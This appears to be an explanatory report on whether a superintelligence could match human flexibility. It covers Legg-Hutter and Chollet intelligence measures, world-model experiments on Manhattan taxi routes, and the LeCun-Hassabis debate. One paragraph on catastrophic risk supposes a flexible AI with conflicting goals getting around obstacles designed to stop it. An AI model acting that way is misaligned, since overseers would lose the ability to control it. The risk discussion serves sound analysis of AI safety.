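# Whether a superintelligence could be as flexible as the human mind, and why higher intelligence is hard to picture

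## The question and the terms it depends on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, which most writers take to be a computer program, that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. None exists yet, and researchers disagree about whether one could. Much of the disagreement is about flexibility, which people have and older machines plainly lacked. People learn to do things that none of their ancestors did, such as flying aircraft, proving theorems and writing software, with brains that evolved among foragers who made little more complex than a spear. Some researchers expect artificial systems to match and then exceed this flexibility. Others think that it depends on details of the human brain that no machine shares, or that people are much less flexible than they suppose. Nobody can describe in any detail how a mind better than the human one would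 think, which leads some people to doubt that such a mind is possible and others to fear it.

### Routes and maps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain flexibility with an example about driving in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on the danger of superintelligence. Two people move to a new town. Alice memorizes a separate list of turns for each place she needs to go, such as the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map of the town until she knows it. Alice may well be faster on the routes she has memorized, since Beth has to work out each trip. But Beth can drive somewhere new without directions, which Alice would struggle to do. Beth can also use the map for things Alice's lists don't help with at all, such as avoiding rush-hour traffic or designing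 the streets of another town.

Someone who tested the two drivers only on the trip to the hardware store would find no difference between them, or would rank Alice higher, because that trip doesn't show what each can do next. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should judge generality by how much a system learns, and they apply this to humans. Nobody is born knowing how to build a moon rocket, and evolution cannot have put that knowledge in our genes, because no ancestor ever had a use for it. So the ability must come from learning about unfamiliar things, which people can do much more than mice, though mice can learn mazes.

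AI researchers have often confused having a skill with being able to acquire one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) discusses the AI researcher François Chollet's complaint that the field wavers between treating intelligence as success at particular tasks and treating it as adaptability across environments. Psychologists draw a similar line between crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the capacity to reason about new problems.

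This report distinguishes flexibility from generality. Flexibility is the ability to learn and solve kinds of problems that neither a system's design nor its training prepared it for. Generality is the breadth of goals and environments in which a system succeeds, and it comes in degrees. The two usually go together, but a system can become more general without becoming more flexible. Suppose Alice memorized ten thousand routes, enough to link every pair of addresses anyone ever asks her about. Within the town she would then be about as general as Beth, but she would be no more flexible than before, and still couldn't work out a detour if a bridge closed. This distinction matters for present AI systems because their training covers so much of what people have written that their breadth alone is little evidence of how they would cope with something new.

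### Narrow, human-level and superhuman

Narrow AI performs a fixed set of tasks in one domain, sometimes far better than any person. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play checkers or drive a car. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a self-driving car, likewise, could not make a legal chess move even with a chessboard in clear view of its camera. Narrowness is a matter of degree. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, belonged to a family of algorithms that later set records in chess and played Atari video games well. Those algorithms were still narrow by human standards, but less so than Deep Blue.

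Human-level AI is harder to define, because people differ from one another and no machine has the same strengths and weaknesses as a person. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), set the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposed measuring it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which some writers use to mean human-level AI and others to mean any AI that is not narrow.) *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, describes the results for systems from 2024 and 2025 as "jagged", with high scores in fields that depend on knowledge and severe deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. Such a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task is called a capability profile, and it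 is often more informative than an average. A system can do better than almost everyone at one kind of task and worse than a child at another, so calling it "human-level" on balance hides most of what one would want to know.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, is the classic statement of the idea of a machine beyond the human level. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His definition is still used, though he was wrong in thinking it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

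In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the now usual definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) similarly required the system to far outdo even the most gifted people in almost every field, and he counted social skills and general wisdom among the fields as well as creative work in science. He left open what the system is made of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they are not single intellects and are poor at many things a person does easily. He noted, for example, that one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

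Good and Bostrom both define their machine by its performance, and neither mentions flexibility. In practice, a machine would have to be able to acquire new skills to meet their definitions, because the domains of interest include science, invention and strategy, where most problems worth solving have not been solved before. An enormous stock of ready-made skills might be enough in principle, but it would fall short in those fields. So whether a superintelligence is possible depends largely on whether a machine can be flexible.

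A superhuman mind would still have limits. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky sorts performance within a single domain into five grades: subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than most people all of the time and better than everyone most of the time), strongly superhuman, and optimal, where nothing could do better. A superintelligence in his sense is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. At tic-tac-toe it could be optimal but not strongly superhuman, since a careful child can also play perfectly and force a draw. Its speed and knowledge would also be finite, but Yudkowsky points out that a supernova is finite too, and a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it.

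### What a language model is, and whether it learns routes or maps

Most of the recent argument concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that depend on billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random and are set by training rather than by a programmer. During training, a computer runs the network on text from books, websites and program code, compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more likely. After a huge number of these adjustments, the network predicts text well enough to translate, write programs and answer questions.

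Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings and on tasks whose results a program can check. Improvement increasingly comes from this second stage, called post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific report of that name. In most products the numbers then stay fixed. The model keeps what it picks up in a conversation only while the text, or a note the surrounding software keeps, remains part of its input.

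Training of this kind could in principle produce an Alice or a Beth. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested which it produces, on a small scale and almost literally. They built routes from records of taxi rides in Manhattan and wrote each one as a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. They then trained networks of the same general design as a language model to predict the next direction, without giving them a map. One network, trained only on shortest routes, gave valid directions 99 percent of the time on trips absent from its training, nearly always by the shortest way.

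Then the researchers introduced detours. At each step, with some fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a different legal turn and let it continue from there. When they did this at 1 percent of steps, the share of valid trips fell to 69 percent. It fell to 8 percent when they replaced 10 percent of steps, and to zero when they replaced half. A network trained on random walks through the city still produced valid trips 97 percent of the time when half its turns were replaced. That network was much larger than the first, but size can't fully explain the difference, because a third network, just as large but trained on slightly varied shortest routes, failed like the first. The variety in the random walks seems to account for most of the difference.

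Vafa and colleagues nonetheless concluded that even the wandering network was very far from having recovered the street map. The map they reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same network's internal activity and disagreed. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they could read the taxi's current position from that activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. They also edited the activity to "move" the taxi to a different corner, and in 93 percent of their test scenes the network's next turn was right for the new corner. The network therefore had the map and used it. Its mistakes came mainly from losing track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping form, and late in a long trip, when the signal for the current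 position is weak, the signal for a wrong intersection can override it.

For the network that had learned only shortest routes, the same method gave 12.7 percent, compared with 99.6 percent for the wandering network. It did represent the direction of its destination internally, so it resembled an Alice with a compass. The two groups' findings agree on this network. The contrast between the two networks is good evidence that the same training procedure can produce either kind of learning, depending on the data. It also shows that erratic behavior is weak evidence about what a system has learned, since a system can have an accurate map and use it unreliably.

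How far this applies to large language models is uncertain because Manhattan is a small world with fixed rules. The example is also limited because the wandering network needed 91 million training sequences to learn one city, and its map would be no help in Boston. Beth could move to Boston, buy a map and drive around competently within days. People who ask whether a machine could be as flexible as a human mostly mean this ability to keep making new maps, including maps of things that have nothing to do with streets.

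### Four questions

The subject divides into four questions, which people often argue about as though they were one.

1. Are human beings general, or is the human mind a set of specialized abilities that happens to cover what human beings care about?
2. Does flexibility require human-like intricacy, meaning the detailed, evolved organization of the human brain and body?
3. Could anything be more flexible than a human being?
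4. Can people describe a mind that exceeds theirs, and if they cannot, what can they still infer about it?

Superhuman generality could still make sense even if people are not really general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and others, denies that human cognition is general (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disagrees). Yet the same paper proposes that AI should aim to adapt faster than people do. If humans are specialists, there may be even more room to surpass them. Showing that people are fully general would not do much to show that machines could be too, because human generality might depend on something in the brain that engineers cannot reproduce. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that human-level AI modeled on the brain's networks would be unexpectedly hard if each mental function turned out to rest on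 its own hopelessly complicated inborn design, though he thought the evidence pointed the other way.

Even if the intricacy is necessary, machines could still have it by copying the brain. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as the later book, describes scanning a brain in fine detail and running the result on a computer, where artificial neurons might work a million times faster than living ones. Such a copy would outperform people at a great many things, but it is less clear whether it would be more flexible or only faster. If the intricacy is unnecessary, it follows only that there is more than one way to reach human flexibility. It would still have to be argued how far beyond human flexibility any of them leads.

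Whether anyone can describe what a superintelligence would do is a separate question from whether one could exist. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a long essay against building superintelligence, calls such a system "by definition unpredictable by us". Even if that is right, it is a limit on our ability to predict, not evidence for or against the possibility of such a system. A skeptic who says that no one can explain what a superintelligence would do differently has found a real gap in the case, but the gap would be there whether or not one could exist. Likewise, a vivid account of what a superintelligence would do is no evidence that anyone can build one.

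These questions bear on catastrophic risk because the answers affect what people can do about a machine that is causing harm. If it works as Alice does, they can cut off a tool it relies on or put it in a situation its training never covered, and it will probably fail, as the shortest-route network failed once a tenth of its turns were replaced with others. A flexible system may find a way around such obstacles, even those designed specifically to stop it. This becomes a serious worry if the system's goals also conflict with human ones. Good recognized a version of the problem in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. How much flexibility a system would need to cause a catastrophe is a separate question, and it may not need to be superintelligent.

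## How generality is defined and measured

Since generality comes in degrees, it should be measurable, and several researchers have proposed formulas for measuring it. If one of these formulas worked without arbitrary choices, people could place mice, humans and machines on one scale, and a superintelligence would be a system that ranks far above any human. Critics reply that no such scale exists, and some conclude that the idea of superintelligence is meaningless.

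### Success across all computable environments

The best-known formula comes from *Universal Intelligence*, in which Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced informal definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI to one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to those actions with observations and a reward, a number that is higher when the agent is doing well. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. Always guessing one is best if the coins are fair, but a good player would notice if they were biased and change the guess. Almost any game, test or practical problem fits this framework, because the rewards define the goal.

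The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

E is the set of all computable environments (those a computer program could simulate) whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one about one in a million.

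Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A formula with a fourth power in it gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the weights.

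The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation scores higher. One that also remembers its own last two moves scores higher still, because it can discover, for example, that an environment gives rewards only when it alternates between two actions. Deep Blue scores very low, below even the agent with the simple table, because it excels in one environment with a small weight and fails in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score. Much of the brain is specialized for human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might outscore us.

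Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness concede that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a more basic problem, which is that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. Science, business and politics presumably take far more than that to describe, so two agents could differ enormously in their ability at all three and still have nearly the same score.

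The value of K also depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes each K by at most a fixed number of bits. This doesn't matter for many purposes, but it can matter here because the weights are powers of two, so a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

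Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how bad the effect could be. The paper considers AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run and that by definition gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that gives no further reward after the first action AIXI takes, but full reward after any other. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short description that it gets nearly all the weight. Measured with this machine, AIXI scores close to 0, and every agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. A related construction can bring any strategy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score.

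Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in these proofs are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One could require a machine that is easy to translate into some standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter therefore call the measure "entirely subjective". That seems right if the aim was a scale independent of human choices. But people who fix a reasonable machine in advance can still compare agents coherently, and the order of the simple agents above doesn't seem to depend much on which one they choose.

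### Efficiency at learning new skills

Another limitation, whatever the weights, is that a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure shows generality but doesn't prove flexibility. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could get very close to AIXI's score by storing a table of what AIXI would do for some large number of steps and looking up each move. Such an agent would be like Alice, the driver who memorizes routes, but on a much larger scale. Legg and Hutter would not object, since in their view it doesn't matter whether a system looks intelligent on the inside. Their measure does reward fast learning indirectly, because an agent loses reward while it is finding out what works, but an agent that had the answers from the start avoids that loss.

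Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from this problem. Developers can "buy" skill at any task they know about in advance, by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data, so skill alone shows little about the system that has it. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some notation, each task contributes

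value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in some chosen scope. Where training could go in several ways, the formula weights each course of training by its probability, and courses that leave the system short of the required skill add nothing.

The terms have exact definitions, which use the same notion of program length as K. Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contains before training. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a chess program is barely penalized for also containing a dictionary. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, added up step by step. Lessons therefore count only until the learner has everything it needs, which might take ten lessons for a fast learner and a hundred for a slow one.

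Generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much of an adequate solution is still missing given the system's starting state and the shortest program that performed perfectly in training. Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. In training, a system learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are "true", but this rule mislabels the test point at −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. A system that keeps only what it needed in the past will do badly when the future differs from the past.

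Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs 0.4 units of experience and the second needs 1.0, the first scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. Chollet's formula divides by the sum of what a system knew at the start and how much experience it needed, while Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for either. Alice scores zero on Chollet's formula because the trips she has memorized have a generalization difficulty of zero, and she doesn't reach the required skill on new trips.

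Chollet's measure is therefore much closer to flexibility than Legg and Hutter's. But it is a rate, so it doesn't tell us how much a system will eventually be able to do. A system that learns slowly but has a thousand lifetimes of data might end up able to do more than any person. Chollet recognizes this and treats the highest skill a system can reach as a separate quantity, its "potential". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficiency at acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. Chollet himself claims only that the definition is useful.

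The formula is also no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's. A language model's priors are particularly hard to estimate, because one would have to know how much of the solution was in the training text. As a practical substitute, Chollet created ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require only knowledge people are thought to have from birth, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added.

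Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. He treats the value of each task in his formula as subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, one gives high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest. He would compare two systems only over tasks that both can learn and at a skill level that both can reach.

### Generality without capability

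Both formulas give a single number, which hides the capability profile behind it. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives the example of two agents that take five tests. One scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, and the other 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Both average 0.8, but the first seems more general.

Hernández-Orallo defines a general agent as one that can do nearly everything up to some level of difficulty, which can be high or low. This definition is his answer to two problems. The first is that how little an agent's scores vary is a poor measure of generality when tasks differ in difficulty, because any sensible agent does better on easy ones. The second, deeper problem is that an agent with limited resources has to favor some problems over others, which seems to imply that no real agent could be general.

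He plots the share of tasks an agent accomplishes at each difficulty h. Capability, ψ, is the area under the curve. Generality is higher the more closely the curve resembles a step, with complete success up to some difficulty and complete failure beyond it. It equals 1 divided by the spread, √(2m − ψ²), where m is the area under the curve after multiplying its height at each point by h.

An agent that accomplishes every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has a capability of 10. Its m is 50, so its spread is √(100 − 100) = 0 and its generality is infinite. An agent that accomplishes half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 20 also has a capability of 10, but its m is 100, so its spread is √(200 − 100) = 10 and its generality is 0.1. The second agent can do some tasks that are far too hard for the first, but fails at some easy tasks that the first accomplishes. Present AI systems,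 whose abilities are uneven, are more like the second.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed article, develops the same separation between generality and capability. People often confuse the two, but a system can become more general without becoming more capable, and vice versa. Researchers still have to choose which tasks to include and whether to measure difficulty from the tasks themselves or from how often some population fails at them. Even switching to a logarithmic scale of difficulty changes the capability figures.

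The metric also shows when a single scale would be legitimate. If two agents both have infinite generality, the more capable one accomplishes everything the other does, so nobody could reasonably dispute the ranking. This no longer follows when generality is finite, because one agent may accomplish a larger share of the tasks at every level of difficulty and still fail at some that the other can do.

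### The case against a single scale

Adding up performance in different environments assumes that it can be measured on a common scale. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies this assumption in the weights of Legg and Hutter's formula and argues that, without it, the idea of a single best algorithm for intelligence loses its meaning.

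The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a popular version of the objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium. He compares the scale of intelligence to the old ladder of nature, which put fish below reptiles and humans at the top. Biologists gave up the ladder because every living species has been evolving for equally long, and Kelly thinks we should give up the scale too. If the scale were real, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus, but he knows of no evidence for any such ranking. He writes that a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, though it is dim in other ways. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

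Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully that intelligence and its generality can't be reduced to a number without arbitrary choices. Imagine that someone sorts all cognitive tasks into types, gives each type a weight, tests a system on all of them and combines the results into a score of 3.56. Someone else could choose other types and weights that are about as plausible and get a very different score, and no fact would settle which of them was right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still accept that intelligence is a capacity to achieve goals by using information, and that it can be more or less general.

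Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which mixes superhuman ability with subhuman failures in patterns unlike those of human, or "familiar", intelligence, sometimes within a single domain. Their main example is image-recognition software. Researchers can alter a picture in ways that no person would notice and make the software label it as something absurd. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such software responds consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, which challenges some critics' view that these mistakes prove the software has learned nothing real about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to human optical illusions, which nobody counts as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

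An error no human would make is weak evidence against a machine's general intelligence, and a high IQ score is equally weak evidence for it. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single score is quite informative for comparing people. But this correlation is not guaranteed to hold for a machine that is built differently.

In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane goes further than objecting that intelligence has too many dimensions. He thinks it has no hidden nature to measure, because the word expresses an evaluation, as "moral" and "rational" do. What counts as thinking or acting intelligently depends on the context. Someone who is poor at mathematics may understand other people extremely well, and we rightly call that intelligence too. Scientists can study people's cognitive capacities, but Crane denies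 that there is any single scale for ranking people, machines and animals. He infers that there is no such thing as superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### Better on every axis

The objection to a single scale is easy to see in an example with two tasks and three systems.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights ¼ and ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 52.5 |
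| B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 63.75 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 82.5 | 76.25 |

A ranks above B when the two tasks have equal weight, but B ranks above A when the first task has one quarter of the weight and the second has three quarters. The order flips when the first task carries 5/11 of the weight, or about 45 percent. The scores don't determine whether its weight should be above or below that point, so it makes no sense to ask which of A and B is "really" more intelligent.

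System C, however, beats both A and B whatever the weights, because it is better at each task. C is said to dominate A and B. To show this, we only need to know which system does each task better, so we don't need a common unit for comparing performance across tasks.

Even without an overall scale of intelligence, "more intelligent" can mean better on every axis. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to this, since it refers to "virtually all domains of interest" and not to an overall score. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the online supplement to their book. They answer no to the title question but argue that a large qualitative gap could still open between AI and humans, as one did between humans and chimpanzees.

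I think this refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and Crane's inference that there is no such thing as superintelligence because there is no scale of intelligence.

Crane could still reply that if judgments of intelligence depend on context, some of the axes may themselves be unclear. We can check whether a proof is valid or who won a chess game, but people can disagree about who handled a grieving friend more intelligently. Bostrom's definition covers social skills and general wisdom as well as science, so it rests partly on judgments of this sort.

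Dominance is also rare. If the result on each task were an independent coin toss, one of two systems would beat the other on every task half the time if there were two tasks, but only once in 512 times if there were ten. Correlations between abilities make dominance more common, which is one reason rankings of people seem natural. Strange intelligences are minds for which we can't count on those correlations. Most pairs of very different minds, such as a squirrel and a language model, will therefore be like A and B, with neither more intelligent than the other.

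"Every axis" also cannot mean every possible task. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over the set of all computable environments. If two agents would ever act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. One agent can therefore dominate another only over a restricted list of tasks, which people have to choose. Bostrom's phrase "of interest" restricts the list, but it also makes what counts as superintelligence depend partly on what interests us.

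The word "virtually" in his definition makes the weights matter again, though less than before. Suppose we add a third task, on which A scores 50 and C only 30. C no longer dominates A, but if the first two tasks have equal weights, A overtakes C only when the third carries more than about 47 percent of the total. A system that is far ahead on nearly everything will score higher under most weightings that anyone would defend, and the few exceptions can be inspected.

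The dominance reply can't establish that anything like C will ever exist, and Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel have separate reasons to doubt that it will. Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that machines as a class outdo us at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He thinks that minds, like other engineered things, face trade-offs, so an all-purpose mind will lose to specialists. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from that of AI. They think AI is much more likely to have a mix of strengths and weaknesses relative to us than to surpass us at virtually all intellectual tasks.

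The argument from trade-offs is weaker than it looks, because trade-offs limit what a system can do with a given amount of resources, and C may have more resources than A or B. In Hernández-Orallo's examples, two agents with capabilities of 10.5 and 14.5 have the same generality. An all-purpose machine might also outperform every human even if a specialized machine beat it in each field.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's forecast is harder to dismiss because machines have real deficits, such as unreliable reading of everyday scenes and poor manual dexterity. But a different architecture is mainly a reason to expect a different profile of abilities. C's profile is also uneven, with 95 on one task and 70 on the other, and C is still ahead on both. The absence of a single scale doesn't settle whether a machine's weakest abilities will stay below the human level. That depends on how those abilities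 develop.

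## Whether the human mind is general or specialized

Yann LeCun thinks it is a mistake to treat the human mind as the model of a general intelligence, as discussions of superintelligence usually do when they ask whether a machine could match it. In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized" and that AGI is therefore a misnomer. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

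They disagree about whether the human mind is general, which matters because human achievements are the main evidence that a broadly capable mind is possible. They were not arguing about present AI systems. A month later at Davos, both said that today's language models fall short of human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026).

### The case for specialization

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv gave the fullest version of LeCun's case in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They distinguish two things people mean when they call humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of thing, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and his co-authors argue that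 both are circular, because people draw up the list of tasks from what humans do and then call humans general for being able to do so many of them.

They argue that evolution made people good at whatever survival in the physical world required. They cite Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, have turned out to be much easier. Walking feels easy because we inherit elaborate equipment for it, so how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is. LeCun said on the podcast that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can.

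Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest player ever, yet it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. LeCun attributes this to our slow search and small memory. If each side has about 30 legal moves at every turn, looking two moves ahead for both players means considering 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 lines. A computer can check them all very quickly, but a person has to ignore nearly all of them.

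According to the paper, people feel general despite their limits because they can't perceive their own blind spots. If no human mind could grasp a certain kind of problem, nobody would put it on a list of problems, and the list would still look complete.

The chess example is weak evidence that the human mind is specialized. It shows that human ability is limited in one field, but under Hernández-Orallo's definition of generality, a mind can have limited ability and still be very broad. People can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon although none of their ancestors needed chess to survive, which, if anything, suggests that the human mind is general. Moravec's paradox is also weak evidence for specialization. It explains why we walk without effort, but if evolution equipped us only for physical survival, it is puzzling that anyone can do calculus.

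The point about blind spots is harder to answer, because it could explain away almost any list of human achievements. But it is too strong as stated, because people do find some of their blind spots. The paper itself mentions echolocation, which many animals do far better than we can. AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong gives another example in his essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014): people would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated computer program picked at random would do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict such programs either, so this limit does not set humans apart from other possible minds.

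### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis thinks LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means success across all computable environments and which Hassabis does not claim for people. He calls a system general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He says human brains and large AI models are general in this sense because they are approximately Turing machines, idealized computers with a fixed set of rules and unlimited memory that can run any program. (The physicist David Deutsch goes further and claims that human minds are universal.) Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns. As for Carlsen, Hassabis finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

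Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines. They add that it would not matter if brains were, because people have finite time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Turing machines don't help much in deciding whether the human mind is general. A patient person with pencil and paper can carry out any program by hand, but at one step per second a billion steps would take about 32 years. Carrying out a program is also different from discovering which program solves a problem. An ordinary home computer approximates a Turing machine as well as a brain does, but nobody would call it generally intelligent with no software installed. Something other than the ability to carry out any program must therefore make people more flexible than a home computer.

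But the "tiny sliver" is no better as evidence that people are narrow. Suppose objects differ in 300 yes-or-no features, and a problem consists of sorting all possible objects into two groups. There are 2^300 possible objects, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A mind would need one bit per object to store an arbitrary solution. No physical system could do that for even one such problem, so every possible mind, from a mouse's to a superintelligence's, can handle only a negligible fraction of them. If that makes humans specialized, then everything is specialized, and the word doesn't distinguish a person from Deep Blue.

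### The no-free-lunch theorem

The paper also relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Its version for learning states that every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, when results are averaged over all possible problems and each problem counts equally. For yes-or-no questions, every method is right half the time on average. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no definition of AGI can sensibly require success at everything computable, and that a system succeeds by fitting the particular problems it faces.

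The theorem is easy to check in a small case. There are three inputs, A, B and C, and a function labels each "yes" or "no", so there are eight possible functions. The learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. The table shows how well three rules for guessing do.

| Labels of A, B, C | Repeat B's label | Reverse B's label | Repeat A's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong | right |
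| yes, yes, no | wrong | right | wrong |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong | wrong |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right | right |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right | wrong |
| no, no, no | right | wrong | right |

Each rule is right four times out of eight, and so is any other rule, because whatever labels the learner sees for A and B, exactly two functions fit them, and those two give C different labels.

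If the only possible functions are constant ones, which give all three inputs the same label, then repeating B's label is always right and reversing it is always wrong. This structure is useful even when it is uncertain. If there is a 10 percent chance that the function is constant, and otherwise all eight functions are equally likely, repeating B's label is right 55 percent of the time.

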